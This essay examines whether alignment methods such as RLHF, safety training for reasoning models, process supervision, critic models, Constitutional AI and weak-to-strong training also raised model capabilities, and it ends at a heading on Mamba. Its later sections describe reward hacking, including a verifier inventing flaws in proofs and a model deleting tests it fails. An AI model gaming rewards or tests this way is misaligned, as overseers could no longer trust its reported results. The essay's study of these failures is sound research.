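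Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more from investing in alignment than from training larger models.

The results on academic tests look quite different. The table gives scores without worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better.

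| Test | GPT-3, 175B | Imitation only, 175B | RLHF without the third term, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
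| TruthfulQA (true and informative) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 | 28.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues call the losses an *alignment tax*, meaning performance given up to make a model aligned. RLHF alone lowered scores by over 20 points on SQuADv2 and nearly 15 on translation. Adding the third term recovered most of that, but the DROP score stayed far below GPT-3's. Some of the remaining loss seems to come from the form of the answers, because InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 when the prompt included worked examples (69.9 against 69.8).

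I find the last column the most informative. The small InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at reading, translation and common sense, often by a wide margin. People still preferred it, and the reason can't have been that it knew more.

InstructGPT also became more likely to follow harmful instructions. When prompted for biased text, the largest InstructGPT model produced output with a toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. During training, the raters had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm.

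### The tax depends on the size of the model

Anthropic's researchers had already looked for an alignment tax in simpler methods. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then tested RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

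Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. After training, small models did worse on a wide range of standard tests, which Bai and colleagues call a severe alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt had no worked examples, which they call an "alignment bonus", and about the same when it had them.

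Bai and colleagues also applied the same training to models that had already learned from Python code. The larger models got better at HumanEval, a set of programming problems, even though the crowdworkers had not tested coding and their feedback contained hardly any code. Small models got worse. Bai and colleagues presume that the larger models improved because RLHF had made them better at following instructions in general.

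Bai and colleagues note that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better for that reason alone. Their multiple-choice format also helped large models and hurt small ones. Still, their warning that alignment research on small models alone can mislead seems right, and it matters for the more recent studies below.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to reconcile than alignment and test scores. A preference model (Bai and colleagues' name for a reward model) trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which replies were harmless, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which were helpful. Larger models were better at learning both. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter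 model and by 1.5% in the largest.

### What RLHF added to a model

RLHF mostly made a model use abilities it already had. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but only with careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues had two team members each spend an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3, and the winning prompt considerably improved raters' opinion of the model without giving it any new abilities.

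But a prompt did not close the whole gap, since InstructGPT still won 71% of the comparisons. The TruthfulQA scores also rose from about 25 to about 70 with no obvious new source of facts, which suggests that GPT-3 often could have given the right answer but gave a common misconception instead. In Bai and colleagues' tests, RLHF improved large models on every test except TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts. One exception is weak evidence, but RLHF should help least there if it adds no knowledge.

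The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Raters' demonstrations contain some facts, and long enough training on any reward might build a new skill. But these experiments show little sign of either.

RLHF also made models more useful, which increased revenue. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users two months later. RLHF does not deserve credit for all of those users, and its developers and their critics disagree about how much credit or blame it deserves.

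### How much RLHF sped up AI progress

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He ranked himself among the 100 people who did the most to speed up AI, but not in the top ten.

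Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that its effect was like adding about $10 billion of investment in AI.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Would supervised training have done as well? | Nearly | No, especially at preventing bad answers |
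| Would others have built RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful |
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible, on a broad count | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

The disagreement about money was smaller than it first looked. Christiano initially called the $10 billion increase totally unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting all AI spending, including spending inside companies such as Google, and estimated the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% of that total. Another participant thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. If so, $10 billion would be a fifth of the total, which is much harder to believe.

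They still differed on how much the money would speed up AI. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought this money would be three to five times as effective as the average, because much of it would go directly towards general AI. That alone would raise the estimate to between three and ten weeks. He raised it further, to 8 to 16 weeks, to account for the chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse and the likelihood that investment would attract more investment.

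Both estimates are for ChatGPT, not for RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by supervised learning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, in which case RLHF's share could be close to nothing. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how good a chatbot trained without RLHF would have been.

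The best controlled evidence comes from the InstructGPT experiment, and it supports Habryka's view. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model about 73% of the time over a model of the same size fine-tuned only to imitate demonstrations. Askell and colleagues likewise found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation, though they compared training objectives, not finished chatbots.

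Christiano could reply that imitating demonstrations is not the best alternative. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports that text-davinci-002 scored 78.6 on a reading comprehension test and text-davinci-003 scored 66.8, though the margins of error were around 10 points each. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data. And text-davinci-002 already depended on human ratings, so it is a simpler version of the same idea and doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without alignment research.

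Reading comprehension is also a poor guide to whether a company will dare to release a chatbot. Habryka thought the important advantage of RLHF was control over bad answers, such as offensive ones, which had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. His example was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. He cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so I give this example little weight.

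Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have built RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, so he was poor evidence for what everybody else would have done. The only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline at the time, he said, was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. That is a weakness in Christiano's case, although we can't infer from the absence of rivals before ChatGPT how quickly they would have appeared once chatbots became profitable.

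Christiano had wanted RLHF developed early so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He conceded that those methods mostly didn't work at the scale of GPT-3, and that he had misjudged the model size they needed by about two orders of magnitude, so researchers could have waited for RLHF without losing much. If so, RLHF helped alignment less than he had hoped, whatever its effect on the pace of progress.

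### What safety training costs reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Several research groups have measured how much reasoning ability such a model loses when it then learns to refuse harmful requests, a loss they call a *safety tax*. Most of these studies use supervised training or automatic graders, so they measure the effect of one kind of alignment training, not of RLHF itself.

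In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of harmful requests with safe responses. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions and averaged 63.4% on three tests of maths and science. One dataset, DirectRefusal, paired each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. It cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but also cut reasoning accuracy to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of thought, lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left the model answering 30.8% of the questions harmfully.

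The size of the safety tax seems to depend heavily on the source of the safety examples. Huang and colleagues noticed that a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on a science test when it trained on SafeChain, a set of safety examples from a closely related model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having a model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The model started at 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

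| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered up to 30 points with little loss of safety, but the model was still 9 to 16 points worse at reasoning than when it started. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. They suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. The InstructGPT results suggest something similar about helpfulness.

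*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) goes further by training a model only on answers it generates during training. A frozen copy of the model, given extra safety instructions, guides the training. This gave a better trade-off than training on fixed examples, with the largest gains on small models (almost 9 points for one with 1.5 billion parameters). Most of the change was in the first few words of an answer, where the model either complies or refuses.

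Preference training can also avoid much of the capability loss from safety training. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes a method that ranks several responses by the safety of both the reasoning and the answer. Before a final refinement, the method cut unsafe reasoning from 77.3% to 8.0% and unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.3%, reportedly without harming general reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have eliminated the tax, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They define it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. At each training step there is one direction in which to adjust the weights for safety, *g*ₛ, and another for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two directions conflict, their dot product is negative, and the safety adjustment makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part:

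*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) × *g*ᵣ

For example, in a toy model with two weights, let *g*ₛ be (3, −1) and *g*ᵣ be (0, 2). Their dot product is −2 and |*g*ᵣ|² is 4, so the corrected direction is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The update still improves safety and no longer pushes against reasoning. The guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps. Training also includes reasoning problems, which could hide some of the loss in reasoning ability.

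Alignment training does not always reduce performance, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that happens "inevitably". Bai and colleagues found gains in 2022, and the newer results show that much of the tax comes from careless choices of training data. But the tax is real when developers make those choices, and on present evidence alignment training rarely improves a model's reasoning.

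### A recipe more than an explanation

This was knowledge of how to train a model, and hardly any of it required understanding what happens inside one. Ouyang and colleagues say they could not measure InstructGPT's honesty directly because the model is "a big black box" whose beliefs they could not infer. They found good settings by trying many. The best ratings came with *β* around 0.01 or 0.02, and both 0 and 2 did badly. Raising the penalty for drifting, even to 100 times the default, did not fix the losses on academic tests, but the third term did. In the smaller models without that term, training failed above a certain learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights.

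Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the reward rises roughly in proportion to √*D*, where *D* is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. This is expected because a small change *δ* in the weights changes the reward in proportion to *δ* but changes *D* in proportion to *δ*², so the reward is proportional to the square root of *D*. The relationship helps developers predict how far a model will drift in reaching a given reward. It would hold for many rewards, including ones unrelated to alignment.

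RLHF is therefore a poor example of the transfer claim, as its inherent dual use already suggested. Any transfer here is in practical skill. For example, one lesson from safety work is that a model's performance degrades less when it is trained on text like its own, and this should apply to fine-tuning for any purpose.

RLHF's place in training has also changed. In Huang and colleagues' results, reasoning training raised the average score from 40.8% to 63.4%, far more than RLHF did for InstructGPT on any of the reading or reasoning tests above. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as for correct answers, and used human preferences only in a later stage to make the model more helpful and harmless.

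Developers now also use preference training to repair damage from earlier training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to build models that reason in Cantonese, used it after supervised training had lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores by 20.5 points. DPO recovered 10.2 of those points. The developers attribute the original loss to broken reasoning rather than lost knowledge, which would explain why DPO helped in every category even though it mainly repaired the format of the reasoning. In a larger model, DPO cut the share of answers that reached the length limit from 24.9% to 12.5%. It also made the models wordier and more likely to ignore an instruction to reply with a single letter.

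Rewards no longer come only from human comparisons. Sun and colleagues use a language model to grade safety, and other developers use AI feedback, critic models that point out mistakes, or checks on each step of a model's reasoning.

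## Oversight methods that became ways to train stronger models

Several of these newer rewards grew out of *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise a model on work that humans cannot judge unaided. This is an alignment problem because RLHF rewards whatever the judge approves. If a rater misses a security hole in a program, training makes such holes more likely, and a capable model may learn to write programs that only look correct. Such mistakes are also a problem for developers who only want the model to write better programs.

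Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a hard question are right, and a judge picks which answers the model trains on. If the judge approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones, 46% of the approved answers are right. If the judge approves only a tenth of the wrong ones, 81% are right, and the model learns from much better examples. Developers can already judge answers well when they can check them automatically, so better oversight should help most with work that has no answer key, such as proofs, essays and large programs.

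### Scoring each step of a solution

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning, and rewarding the answer then reinforces the bad reasoning too. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct, usually judged by its final answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. Training a reward model on labels for each step is called *process supervision*.

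Human workers marked the steps of solutions by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, and they stopped marking a solution at its first mistake. The final dataset had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more out of each label, the researchers mostly showed workers wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

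The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its step probabilities:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ

where *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that step *i* is correct and *t* is the number of steps. Four steps at 0.9 each give 0.66. Three good steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.98 followed by a doubtful one at 0.4 give 0.34, so one weak step is enough to sink a solution.

To test a reward model, the researchers had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. With the process reward model, this solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. They also tried recent exam questions, choosing from 100 solutions for each. Majority voting picks the most common answer and needs no reward model.

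| Exam | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The outcome model was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. In a controlled version, the large process model replaced the human workers and labelled the same solutions in both ways to train smaller reward models. The models trained on step labels still did better at every dataset size.

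Lightman and colleagues call this a negative alignment tax, because the method they consider safer also performed better. Their evidence that it performs better is much stronger than their evidence that it is safer, since they judged the reward models by final answers alone. They also did not change the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that a better judge picks better answers, but not how much a model would learn from that judge.

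Later researchers tried to avoid the cost of human labels. In Math-Shepherd, a model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the step scores well if the attempts usually reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. The paper lists Lightman and colleagues' dataset among its forerunners.

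The link to reasoning models is much weaker. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it rewarded only correct final answers and a required format. The model's score on AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided learned reward models for reasoning, both outcome and process, because they are prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Its researchers had other reasons too, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop. In early attempts, they found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

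OpenAI may have used process supervision in its own reasoning models, which would be unsurprising since its researchers worked on the method, but it has said little publicly about how it trained them. So the best-documented early success in reasoning came from a developer that had considered process supervision and rejected it.

### Models that criticise other models' work

A rater can learn from a low score that something is wrong, but not what. To help human raters, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues on OpenAI's scalable oversight team trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes comments pointing out errors in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

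Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT on these rankings. Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors recognise a good critique. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse on the researchers' automated tests.

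On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on each review. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many. This estimate applies only to finding bugs, not to training an assistant. CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than people did, but a person working with it reported fewer than it did alone.

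The result closest to a training improvement concerns ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and showed a second rater those in which the critic reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second rater found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the critic had already selected the suspicious answers, but it suggests that a good deal of ordinary RLHF data contains errors that critics can find.

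McAleese and colleagues say that scalable oversight aims to help the human judge, not to improve the base model. They also say they assumed, without testing it, that catching more bugs would lead to better models. The ideal test, comparing code written by models trained with and without critics, was too expensive. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own and make RLHF worse.

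DeepSeek later used a similar kind of model directly as a source of reward. Its earlier approach works only when a computer can check the answer, which is rarely true of a mathematical proof in ordinary prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and score it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a second model, the generator, to write proofs that the verifier scored highly and to assess its own work. The generator's reward, if it kept to the required format, was

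*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the generator gave itself, and *m* is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its self-assessment. The table shows some invented cases, with *m* set to 1 throughout.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
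| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

An alignment researcher would recognise the last two rows as an incentive to be honest about failure. Shao and colleagues wanted this incentive because a generator that can detect its own mistakes can fix them before it finishes. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded these proofs. The model used a lot of computing, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof.

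In the last two rounds of training, the verifier's labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues sampled many analyses of each proof and accepted a reported fault only if most of several second opinions confirmed it. This is scalable oversight in almost the original sense, although the goal was better mathematics. It shows that a critic's judgements can serve as the main training signal for a strong reasoning model. The resemblance makes it plausible that DeepSeek got the idea from OpenAI's critics, but a company that needed to grade proofs might well have had the same idea anyway. Comparisons with other companies' models do not show how much the verifier contributed, because those models differ in many other ways.

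### Feedback from AI instead of people

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train Anthropic's models to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles and had AI models apply them.

1. A helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, up to four times.
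2. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
3. This model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose the better one according to a principle.
4. A preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons, along with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

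Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new models also almost never gave evasive answers. Some of that advantage comes from the test, because this time the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The human labels used to train the older models came from a period when evasive answers earned good ratings.

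The project also produced practical lessons about training on labels from a model. If the feedback model gave answer A a 70% probability of being better, training on "0.7" worked much better than training on a plain "A". When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities became too extreme, and the researchers got the best results by forcing them into the range from 40% to 60%. These lessons are not specific to harmlessness. Too much training still produced models that were overly harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most answers.

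The undated post *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* asks what it would take to extend Constitutional AI from improving safety to improving quality. R1's training gives part of an answer. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that position would not affect the result, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

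DeepSeek's use of AI feedback to train its reasoning model R1 is documented, but the source of the idea is not. DeepSeek used this feedback only for general requests such as writing. It made R1 more pleasant and useful to talk to, much as human feedback had done for InstructGPT, but there is little sign that it improved R1's reasoning. The main benefit of AI feedback to developers is probably that they can collect preferences quickly and cheaply.

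### Weak models supervising strong ones

All these methods try to improve the judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens if the judge stays weak. Future models may be too capable for people to evaluate reliably, so the researchers, at OpenAI, used small models to represent people and large models to represent those future systems. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling for its performance.

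Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

where *W* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *S* is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and *C* is the strong model's ceiling. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, its student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that merely copied its supervisor would get 0%.

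Students almost always did better than their supervisors. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median PGR over 22 language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that let the student stay confident in its own answers when they disagreed with the labels. In chess puzzles, the plain method recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors, but results improved when the researchers trained a series of intermediate-size models, each on labels from the one before. On the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the plain method usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

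PGR may in effect be a capabilities score. For any fixed pair of models, *W* and *C* are constants, so the only way to raise PGR is to raise the student's accuracy, which an engineer with no interest in alignment would also want to do. In the example above, every 3 points of accuracy add 10 points of PGR. Tests meant for oversight research can have this problem too, since Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores closely track general ability.

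Still, PGR does not capture one important way of making a model more capable, which is raising its ceiling. Suppose a new model has a ceiling of 95% but still reaches only 75% under the weak supervisor. Its PGR is 15/35, or 43%, which is lower than before. PGR measures how much of a model's existing ability the supervisor can bring out, and Burns and colleagues write that the supervisor does not need to teach the strong model new capabilities. PGR is therefore a measure of elicitation, and it is disputed which of the two properties elicitation belongs to. It also reveals little about a model's aims. Confidence in its own answer is good in a model that knows more chemistry than its supervisor, but worrying if the two disagree about what people should value.

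Alignment research here drew on general machine learning and, in a small way, contributed to it. The confidence term is closely related to an established technique for learning from partly labelled data. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when the strong model was first fine-tuned on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the preference labels, and then trained on the weak labels. The same fine-tuning also improved models trained on correct labels, so it was useful beyond weak supervision.

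Any influence of weak-to-strong training on reasoning models is only plausible. A developer with an answer key doesn't need a weak supervisor. DeepSeek's proof training partly resembles passing labels up in stages, since each verifier helps train a generator whose proofs then help improve the next verifier. But DeepSeek started the two models from the same weights, and neither was much weaker than the other. Later theoretical work also gives reason for caution about how far the method can go. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and recommends against training for too long on weak labels.

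### Does stopping reward hacking make training more productive?

Reward hacking is an alignment failure because the model maximizes its score instead of doing the task. It also wastes training. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. If developers had a reward that models could not game, they could presumably train on it for longer. R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards, which is consistent with this. But rule-based rewards also differ from learned ones in other ways, such as having far fewer errors to begin with.

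Verifiers can also game their rewards. At first, Shao and colleagues rewarded theirs only for matching the experts' score for a proof, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They then trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier may still have helped the generator, which has more use for real flaws than invented ones, but Shao and colleagues do not report that effect separately.

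Other researchers want to replace learned judges of reasoning steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back the gameability and opacity that automatic checks had removed from final answers. It proposes building programs from components with declared input and output types, and having a computer check each step against those types. If this works widely, developers will get step-by-step supervision without human labels or a judge that a model can fool. However, the checks only test whether a step matches its declared types, so a step can pass and still be the wrong thing to do.

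Some people who accept all this would still say that catching misbehaviour is different from raising accuracy. A monitor that catches a model deleting the tests its program fails doesn't teach the model to write a program that passes them. Stopping the cheating might even slow learning for a while, because the model would earn fewer rewards.

There is some evidence that oversight can improve a model's reasoning without making the model more capable. Before Lightman and colleagues' work, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared labelling each reasoning step with labelling only the final answer on primary-school maths problems. Step labels reduced the number of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, but final accuracy was about the same. Lightman and colleagues think more step labels would have raised accuracy too. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language,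 which made the model's reasoning easier for people to read but slightly reduced its performance.

The experiment that McAleese and colleagues lacked the resources to run would show whether critics improve the final model, but not whether any improvement came from catching cheating or from catching honest mistakes. To separate the two, researchers could train four copies of a model on the same programming tasks with the same computing budget, using tests the model can tamper with.

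| | Judge ignores honest mistakes | Judge catches honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge ignores cheating** | Ordinary test-based reward | Better marking only |
| **Judge catches cheating** | Misbehaviour monitor only | Both |

The researchers would then give all four models new tasks with hidden tests that no model could tamper with, and record how often each model solved the tasks and how often it tried to cheat. If the monitor alone reduced cheating but didn't change the number of tasks solved, catching misbehaviour would be separate from improving the model. If it also raised the number solved, it would be a training improvement too. The result probably depends on how much the original model cheats, since a model that rarely cheats wastes little of its training on cheating. They would therefore need to repeat the experiment with some tests that are easier to game and some that are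 harder.

In mathematics, researchers could measure the two results separately with a benchmark like *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), which scores the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. One of the benchmark's judges is a process reward model, which the researchers would have to keep out of training. Otherwise the models might learn to satisfy that judge, and the experiment would measure that instead.

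## Interpretability findings used to build better or cheaper models

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internals, which developers don't need to do to use RLHF or scalable oversight. Their work is therefore the most direct test of the argument's third step, the move from understanding a model to improving it. If that step is sound, some of their findings should by now have led to models that are more capable or cheaper to run.

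Engineers sometimes credit a finding they could have done without, so credit alone proves little. A finding can influence a model in four ways:

- *Suggestion*: the finding gave someone the idea for a new design.
- *Test task*: researchers turned the finding into a small exercise and used it to compare designs.
- *Explanation*: the design came first, and the finding showed why it worked.
- *Tool*: developers run an interpretability method as a working part of training or use.

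Suggestions and tools support the third step directly. A test task supports it weakly, because it speeds up a search without showing what to build. An explanation supports it only if someone uses it. Even a tool provides little support if a simpler method without interpretability works as well.

### Induction heads

The best-known case starts with a component of the *transformer*, the design behind most language models. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *attention heads* calculate how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. A head gives every available token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights:

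weight of token *j* = e^*s*ⱼ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ)

The weights always add up to 1. The head then collects information from the tokens in proportion to their weights.

An *induction head* works with a second head to complete patterns that have already appeared in the text. If a document mentions "Harry Potter", the induction head helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The entry for "Potter" now records that "Harry" came first.
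2. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, gives a high score to any entry that records "Harry" as the token before.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which makes "Potter" a more likely next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, presented evidence that induction heads do much more than copy. The researchers think these heads play a major role in *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. An induction head works from the text in the prompt, so it can continue a sequence that never appeared in the training data.

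Later experiments support this, at least for small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head while models learned to predict made-up sequences. Models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

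In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form during training. In a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. This might be a reason to start training on short texts, but the result comes from a minimal task and a modified architecture, and it may not hold for full-size models.

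### From induction heads to Mamba

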